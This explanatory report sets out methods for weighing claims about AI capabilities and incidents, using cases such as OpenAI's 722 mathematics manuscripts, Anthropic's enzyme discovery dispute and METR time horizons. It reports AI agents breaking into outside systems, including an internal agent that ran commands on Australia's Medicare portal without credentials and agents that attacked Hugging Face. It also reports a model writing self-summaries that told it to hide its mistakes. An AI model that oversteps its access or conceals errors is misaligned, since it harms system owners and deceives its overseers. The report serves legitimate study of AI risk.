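The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists them on a website that marks which are open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten of them that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

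Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his site means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found papers by other people that solved the problems. Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil's was false even if he meant the same thing.

Weil deleted his post, so anyone tracing the claim now depends on other people's quotations, which can also depart from the original. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom complained of a "misinterpretation", a milder charge than the one he made. Some of the debunking overcorrected. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Bloom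 was objecting to how people at OpenAI had described the result, and he credited GPT-5 with finding references he hadn't known about. Such searches are useful in a field with a scattered literature, and The Decoder reported that the mathematician Terence Tao sees them as AI's most immediate value in mathematics.

The correction was about what one model did in 2025, and it doesn't show that AI can't solve open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* has since introduced a benchmark built on the problems on Bloom's site. It counts 1,217 problems there, of which 652 remain unsolved.

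### Why the full report matters

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey and a blog post summarising it. One question was when AI systems would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

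Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of those who gave early dates didn't think the milestone would mean much. In the full report, they explain that the human score dates from 2024 and comes from different questions, and that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data counts for more than judgement. They also note that the organisers test several AI systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass by luck. If each of 50 systems had an independent 2% chance of passing by luck (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

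Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and advertises them at the end of its article, so it benefits if readers doubt that AI can match its forecasters. The article was also slightly unfair to the blog post, which did mention that the significance of the milestone "is debated". But it printed the passages from the blog post and the report side by side, so readers can check them without trusting the company. The 2028 median does not change, but the full report explains that beating the benchmark would be fairly likely even if AI were not much better than people at judgement, so beating it would be weaker evidence that AI has overtaken them.

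### Whose figure it is

Developers' own figures come from the people with the best access and often the most to gain. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, for example, estimates that the average result in a large release of proofs used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Outsiders can't measure that, or how much of a company's own research AI now does.

An independent measurement comes from someone who ran the test or did the count themselves and has no stake in the result. Their access also matters, because an outside evaluator who tests a finished model for a week may learn little about how it behaved in training.

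Readers can't judge the position or motives of a leak's source, so they have to rely on the outlet's record and on whether anyone later confirms the story. The word "reportedly" is often the only sign that a writer is passing on somebody else's reporting. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) uses it to describe OpenAI's hope of reaching a stock market valuation of up to $1.4 trillion.

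Several outlets repeating one report count as one source. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* carry the same Reuters story, which relayed an announcement by Anthropic. An assessor who treated them as separate evidence would become too confident in the claim. Assessors can usually recognize this repetition from identical quotations and an agency's name in the byline.

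### Anthropic's enzyme announcement

Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that its model Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a run of short repeated sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for a known enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein.

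Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and that nobody yet knows what the system does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council the same day that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Anthropic's first experiments suggest that the system could be programmable, as CRISPR is, but they don't show that it can edit genes.

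Within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed the claim that Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said his group had studied the system for four years without publishing, had been sharing its research with Claude, and had work that matched the new finding. He worried that this research had entered the model's training data, which Anthropic denied. The New York Times reported the dispute on 27 September, and The Irish Times reprinted the report as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Two days after the New York Times report, Bassi (2026) still wrote in Smithsonian's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

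If both sides are telling the truth, Claude found something in DNA data that specialists had already found. The Copenhagen group would deserve credit for seeing it first, but the result would still be good evidence of what Claude can do. If the group's unpublished work reached the model, the result is much weaker evidence of independent discovery. Other biologists can check whether the repeats exist, but finding out how Claude noticed them would require Anthropic's training records and the agents' logs. The group's dated conversations with Claude could establish only what the group shared and when.

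Both parties have something at stake. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and the Copenhagen group could lose credit for years of work. Even the outside praise came through Anthropic, which gave the press CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang's comment that the repeats were "genuinely intriguing".

### Two grading systems from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have long had to use reports from sources with motives of their own. The Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence and which NATO countries still use, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability the analyst cannot judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for information whose truth the analyst cannot judge. The analyst chooses the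 letter and number separately because a source's reliability does not settle whether a particular report is true.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for analysis in US intelligence agencies, covers the judgement that an analyst draws from the reports. It separates likelihood from confidence. For likelihood it fixes the meaning of ordinary words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
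| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Two analysts can both give a likelihood of 60%, one after reading a hundred documents and the other after one. The directive tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

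The enzyme announcement makes two claims, so it needs two grades. Anthropic might earn a B, "usually reliable", for technical results. Experts accepted its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that same month, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The claim that the repeats exist as described is a 2, "probably true", because it fits well with other biological knowledge, including a comparable but distinct system that Amodei said a Stanford team had described independently. The claim that Claude found them without help from the Copenhagen group's unpublished work is a 6, because the evidence that would settle it is inside Anthropic.

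| Claim | Admiralty code | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repeats and neighbouring genes exist as described | B2 | Very likely | Moderate |
| Claude found them without the group's unpublished work | B6 | Likely | Low |

These grades are judgements, and someone else might reasonably put the second likelihood at "roughly even chance". The low confidence means that checking Anthropic's records could raise or lower that likelihood a lot. The Admiralty letter grades the source as a whole, which is a weakness here because a company may be very reliable about how many agents it ran but less reliable about how little its scientists helped.

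### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant enough. If each family answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the problems. An independent group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release but had not endorsed the findings.

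OpenAI made no secret of the uneven checking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A formalised result is one that somebody, or some model, has translated into a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The published figures for how many results have passed such a check do not agree:

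- About a third came with formal proofs on 6 October, according to Quanta Magazine.
- About half had not been fully verified at publication, according to a company representative quoted by the news site Retraction Watch, as Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays.
- About 42% of the "main results" have a Lean formalisation, according to the repository as cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), an article of 29 November.

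These figures could all be right, since a "result" might be a manuscript, a family or the main theorem of a family, and OpenAI has said that it will add formalisations as it obtains them. Because "result" may mean different things in the first and last figures, they don't establish that the share rose from 33% to 42% in eight weeks. The best available estimate is that computers have checked roughly two-fifths of the main results. None of these figures measures how many manuscripts outside mathematicians have read and accepted.

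Human checking has covered much less. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Within a day of publication, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The three withdrawn are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, which is a minimum for the error rate because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious.

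Accounts differ on who caught the sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* credits OpenAI, citing Retraction Watch. Infobae also credited OpenAI in October, but in November it credited outside experts, citing Scientific American. The answer affects how far to trust OpenAI's internal checks on the other manuscripts, so it is worth checking Retraction Watch and Scientific American directly rather than choosing between secondhand accounts.

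Lean, a program that checks proofs, can confirm that code proves the statement written in the code, but a person still has to check that the theorem and argument in the code match those in the paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the code did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs.

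### When only the company can know

Mathematical claims are unusually easy to trace because a proof contains its own evidence, which anyone with the skill can check. But developers keep private much of the evidence about catastrophic risk, such as what a model did during training or which incidents staff noticed and fixed. Samadi argues that no system card could reproduce the whole internal record. An assessor who rejected all self-reports from developers would avoid some hype but also discard most of what anyone knows about the newest models.

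She can discount self-reports instead of ignoring them. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model can do some dangerous task. An independent laboratory reports that it can, and she thinks the laboratory would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 16, and her estimate rises to 64%. Now suppose the report comes instead from a developer that wants to seem ahead of its rivals, and she thinks it would report this 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 3, and her estimate rises to 25%. If she ignored the developer's report, her estimate would stay at 10%.

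Readers should discount a company's claim more when it serves the company's interest. OpenAI gained nothing obvious by withdrawing three manuscripts a day after announcing them, so its admission that they were wrong deserves more trust than its claim that the others push forward "the frontier of human knowledge". Warnings about danger are harder to classify, because a company that calls its own model dangerous invites regulation but also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful.

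Selective reporting is a harder problem than false reporting. A company can publish only true results and still mislead people by leaving out the failures, which is why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. With dangerous capabilities, the worry is instead that the company might publish only the reassuring tests. An assessor who knows that a company ran a test can treat an unpublished result as some evidence, but she can't do this if she doesn't know the test took place. The same results are therefore stronger evidence if the company committed to publishing them before it ran the tests than if it chose to publish them afterward.

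Companies sometimes announce a result without releasing the evidence. In late October OpenAI said its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It began to describe such output as "raw research data" and to ask outside specialists to organise the checking, according to KultureGeek's *OpenAI annionce trois nouvelles percées scientifiques et change sa méthode de publication*. The five physicists in charge of the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof kept it private because they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. Until they release it, an assessor can record the result as a developer's claim that no outsider has been able to check, and make a note to return to it.

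## Establishing the dates behind a claim

A claim from a good source can still mislead someone who attaches the wrong date to it. In late September 2026, the public learned that an AI agent had broken into an Australian government website. The break-in had happened in June, OpenAI had known about it since August, and the agent ran on a model the company had not released. A reader who took the story as evidence of what released models were doing in September would have been wrong about both the time and the model.

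### Seven dates

A claim can involve seven dates. Four are when the developer trained the model, tested it, started using it internally and released it. If the claim concerns an incident, the other three are when the incident happened, when it was disclosed, and when the account of it was last revised.

| Date | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Training | Could the model have learned the answers from its training data? |
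| Testing | What could this version do, with the tools that the testers gave it? |
| Internal use | Since when could the model cause an accident at the company or escape from it? |
| Release | Since when could outsiders misuse it? |
| Event | How often do incidents happen, and is the rate rising? |
| Disclosure | What could an outsider have known at the time? |
| Latest revision | Does the figure or account still stand? |

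Which date matters most depends on the threat model. Outsiders can't misuse a closed model until its developer releases it or someone steals it, so assessing misuse requires the release date. A model can escape its developer's control as soon as the developer runs it, so assessing loss of control requires an earlier date, which companies often don't publish. The training date can help with disputes about originality. In the enzyme case, Claude could not have learned the Copenhagen group's work from its training data if Anthropic had finished training the model before the group shared anything.

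### Cases in which agents reached outside systems

This table lists cases in which AI agents entered or used systems outside their developer's control. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise, and each delay ends when the public could first learn of the case.

| Case | Event | Disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 16 September | About 11 months |
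| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents share a workbook through a public site | April | 16 September | About 5 months |
| OpenAI model uses an exposed access key | 15 May | 16 September | 124 days |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | About 19 September | About 4 months |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Government 10 September, public 24 September | 97 days |
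| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3–5 days |
| OpenAI agents enter US government and university sites | Summer | About 25 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI reports a further hack to the New South Wales government | About the end of September | By 6 October | Government told within 48 hours |

The Medicare dates, which come from the Australian prime minister and government records, are firmer than the May date for Google's case. The May date comes from bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language news item that mentions the case in passing and calls it the first known of its kind. That can't be right if Claude models were already entering outside organisations in April, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports. Someone who knew only the event dates public before 30 July might have thought Google's case was the first, but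 the earlier cases were on record by September.

The Hugging Face case is the exception among the delays because Hugging Face, the victim, detected and announced the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. In most of the other cases, no one else could learn of the incident until the developer found it in its own records.

OpenAI published three of the cases on 16 September in a batch of six, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the company conceded its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. Other developers, including Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were also slow, reporting incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

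Press accounts seem to disagree about when the incidents in the batch occurred. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that they covered behaviour observed over roughly the past six months, but The Indian Express dated one of them to October 2025. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the dates on which OpenAI discovered the incidents, and gives 25 May for what appears to be the October case. Martin and The Indian Express could therefore both be right, if "observed" means that OpenAI noticed the behaviour in that period. Martin's statement that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack "weeks later" is harder to reconcile with the record, since 20 July was only nine days after the attack began.

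### Counting by month

Seven of the nine cases have both an event and a disclosure that we can place in a particular month. Counting Anthropic's case from its earliest intrusion gives this:

| Month | Events | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1 | 0 |
| April 2026 | 2 | 0 |
| May | 2 | 0 |
| June | 1 | 0 |
| July | 1 | 2 |
| August | 0 | 0 |
| September | 0 | 5 |

The five cases that appeared in the news in September happened between October 2025 and June 2026, with no more than two in any month. Someone following the news would have seen nothing until July and then these five cases in September, and might have concluded that agents had suddenly become much more dangerous.

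The disclosures arrived together partly because the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI and Anthropic to search their records for other incidents. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian parliament that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI's review reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An assessor who treats each old case as a new warning sign is therefore partly measuring how hard the companies are looking.

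Counting incidents by event date is also biased, because it undercounts the most recent months. Suppose that four incidents happened every month and that each took 97 days to become public, as the Medicare breach did. On 30 September an assessor would know of no incident after 25 June, and her chart would wrongly suggest that incidents had stopped. The zeros for August and September in the table are therefore weak evidence of improvement.

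The table is also far from complete. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Nine cases are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that the spring of 2026 was less quiet than it seemed. An assessor who lowered her estimate at the time because no agent seemed to have broken into anything should reverse that reduction.

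### The Medicare portal

The portal held aggregate statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government presented to parliament on 23 November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time on 19 June, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency and turned to the portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

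OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at a public inbox for security tips at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact, informed the country's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September.

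Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September and said it happened on 18 June (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). The email came 83 days after the breach in both American and Australian time. Subtracting 18 June from 10 September gives 84 days because the first is the American date of the breach and the second is the Australian date of the email.

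The full 97 days before the public announcement divide into three periods, with different people responsible for each:

- For up to 54 days, OpenAI had not noticed or recorded what its agent had done.
- For at least another 29 days, it knew and did not tell the Australian government.
- For the last 14 days, the government had the email and the public did not know.

The first period is the most informative about catastrophic risk, because a company cannot stop behaviour that it hasn't noticed. The second is evidence of how willing the company is to report. OpenAI attributed the second period to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

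The government chose to wait for part of the final fortnight. On 18 September, a minister's staff who had read about OpenAI's batch of six incidents worried that the company might publish this one too. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to go public without mutual agreement. Albanese made the announcement in a week when he was urging the United Nations to act on AI, and a journalist asked him whether that had affected the timing. He answered that the government had been establishing the facts.

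On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and said that OpenAI had waited in order to understand more of the facts. He said its staff had also considered the matter technical, so they had written to technical contacts instead of ministers. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, which had allowed it to report the later New South Wales case within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement on 83 days, but it is a single case that the company chose to cite.

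The reported number of affected websites changed over time. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, published on the day of Albanese's announcement, reports that the agent may have interacted with three other sites and that the deputy prime minister considered those contacts "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government sites. The earlier article remains online, and a reader who found only that one would have an outdated account of how far the activity went.

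On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach, but did not release the full report. It plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). None of this is yet a legal duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting deadlines and set no start date. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

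### A survey that took 21 months to publish

Research can be as out of date as incident reports. AI Impacts, a research group, regularly asks AI researchers when they expect various advances and how likely they think very bad outcomes are. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

The previous survey's results had come out much faster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the answers of 2,778 researchers in January 2024, about three months after they were surveyed. People kept using those answers while they waited for new ones. In July 2025, a forum user asked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that the new results should be out soon. At the end of October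 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed them as "coming soon".

The researchers who answered in December 2024 could not have considered any incident in the table above. A September 2026 headline that cited the survey for what AI researchers "now" believe would therefore be wrong, however careful the survey was. If an assessor had raised her estimate because of events in 2025 and 2026, the survey would not be evidence that researchers had seen those events and remained calm.

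The delay can also distort trends. The two surveys collected their answers about 14 months apart, but AI Impacts published them 32 months apart. If the median forecast for some milestone had moved a hypothetical seven years closer between the surveys, opinion would have shifted by half a year per month. Someone who used the publication dates would calculate less than half that rate.

A recent report can contain evidence of several ages. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh stopped collecting data for the assessment of governments in their November 2026 report on 31 August, so the assessment can't reflect laws or reporting rules adopted later. One of their charts groups models by when they became available, but some of the scores come from later tests. A reader could easily assume that testers already knew those scores when the models came out.

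### Between internal use and release

A developer's staff usually use a new model before customers can. During that time the model may write code, run experiments and work as an agent inside the company.

The usual length of this period isn't public, but incidents in 2026 give some minimum figures for OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an incident on 18 July that involved an unreleased model from the Astra family. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 47 days later, on 3 September. The model in the incident may have been an earlier version, so a more cautious minimum for Astra itself is 27 days, counted from 7 August. OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security standards on that date, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79*. The true gap could be much longer in either case, because the model was already running on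 both dates. Some internal models may never be released.

Independent testing adds to the delay. Many outside researchers can't start until a model is released, and they then need time to run and publish a study. The one randomised trial of AI help with laboratory biology, for instance, used models from mid-2025. Suppose developers use a model for two months before releasing it, a study of it appears six months after release, and the length of task models can complete doubles every four months. When the study appears, the developers' newest internal models would be able to complete tasks four times as long as the studied model could.

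The released model may also differ from the one that staff used. The agent in the Medicare breach lacked the safeguards of public models, and OpenAI had removed the guardrails from the models that attacked Hugging Face. Even an accurate, up-to-date test of the public version could therefore reveal little about what an internal version would do. This matters less for misuse by the public, since most attackers have only the released model. It matters more for loss of control, because the system that poses the risk is newer and often less restricted than the one covered by public evidence.

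### Stating a finding

An assessor can avoid most of these mistakes by recording three things with every finding: the exact model version, the date of the test or observation, and the date on which she read the source. "OpenAI's models hide their mistakes 2% of the time" contains none of them. The percentage reported by Mediafax and the discovery date given by Financial Express support a narrower statement:

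*During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 2.15% of the summaries that the model wrote to continue its own work, because they contained instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. OpenAI discovered the behaviour on 9 July 2026. Sources read on 1 December 2026.*

The version matters here because the same behaviour appeared in only 0.27% of the summaries from GPT-6 Astra's training. The date of discovery stands in for a test date, which is acceptable if the assessor labels it as a discovery date. If a source gives no test date, she should write "not stated" rather than the date of publication. The reading date shows which version of the source she relied on. METR, for example, lowered some of its published figures in March 2026, so two people could correctly copy different numbers for the same model if one looked in February and the other in April.

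## Interpreting benchmark scores and capability trends

A finding can mislead readers who don't know what its number measures, even if the model and dates are right. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of AI reasoning, published two correct results for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### What a score measures

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a score is usually the share of tasks that a system completes. The system includes more than the model. The harness, which is the software around the model, presents each task, carries out the model's actions and controls what it can remember. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. An assessor can make six checks before relying on a score:

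| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks are in the test, and how similar are they to the work that matters? |
| Harness | What tools, memory and reasoning time did the model have? |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and how did the testers treat cheating? |
| Success rate | Does the figure describe what the system does half the time, or nearly always? |
| Contamination | Had the model seen the tasks or answers in training? |
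| Errors | Are the answer keys and automatic checks right? |

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with its Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long histories. With these features, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning on this test.

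OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's higher score then spread in a misleading comparison. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

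An assessor should use the Standard figures to compare models, but the highest credible figure to judge what a company or an attacker could get a model to do, since neither has to use ARC Prize's interface. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, says it got 99.95% from Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, some of the ability that readers credited to Astra was already available from an older model with better software.

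Even a perfect score on these games reflects only a narrow range of ability. ARC Prize points out that they are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations, and it does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a model has fixed each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a flawless programmer might score only 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A model that scores well above 84% may therefore be recalling details that the tests require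 but the problem descriptions omit. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated it "Flawed" in September.

Errors in a benchmark can also create the appearance of a plateau. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, that corrected errors in 42% of them. If a benchmark's answer keys were wrong for 42% of its problems, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 58%, and sceptics might conclude that progress had stalled.

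The corrections matter less to the large rise on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best model scored about 5% on the original 50 problems in July 2025, and OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on the corrected set of 43. The two sets differ, but even if 42% of the original problems had been faulty and the old marking had rejected a correct answer to every one of them, the true 2025 score would still have been under 50%. Most of the rise must therefore come from real improvement or leaked answers.

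### How METR computes a time horizon

Percentage scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare, and they stop being informative once they approach 100%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed measuring models by their time horizon instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

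METR pays professionals to do its tasks and averages their successful times, or estimates the time if nobody finished. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR's March 2026 analysis gives the curve that it fits to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The fit produces two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the 80% horizon:

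80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which it is predicted to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The gap between them depends on β, the steepness of the logistic curve relating success to the natural log of task length. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, it is about five times the 80% horizon, and β is about 0.84. The predicted success rate is then 91% on one-hour tasks and 12% on tasks that take a working month.

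The threat model determines whether the relevant rate is the chance of succeeding at least once or the chance of succeeding every time. An attacker who needs one success in ten tries has a 99.9% chance if each try works half the time. A system that must complete ten steps without a mistake has a 0.1% chance if each step works half the time, and only an 11% chance if each works 80% of the time. These calculations assume the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent attempted tasks close to its time horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so retrying would have helped only with the rest.

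METR also corrects some common misreadings of time horizons. A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than experienced staff. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. A thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

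The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's January 2026 update expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228. With no change to the models themselves, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89.

### The March 2026 revision and the 16-hour limit

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overstates their horizons. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

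Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in the March analysis, but it had occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. The horizon fell because the easy failures had been flattening the fitted curve of success rate against task length. The same change almost doubled the model's 80% horizon, to over two hours. METR also left out the public tasks, which reduced the 50% horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

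These results are so sensitive because the test has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. A model near this limit fails too few tasks for METR to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

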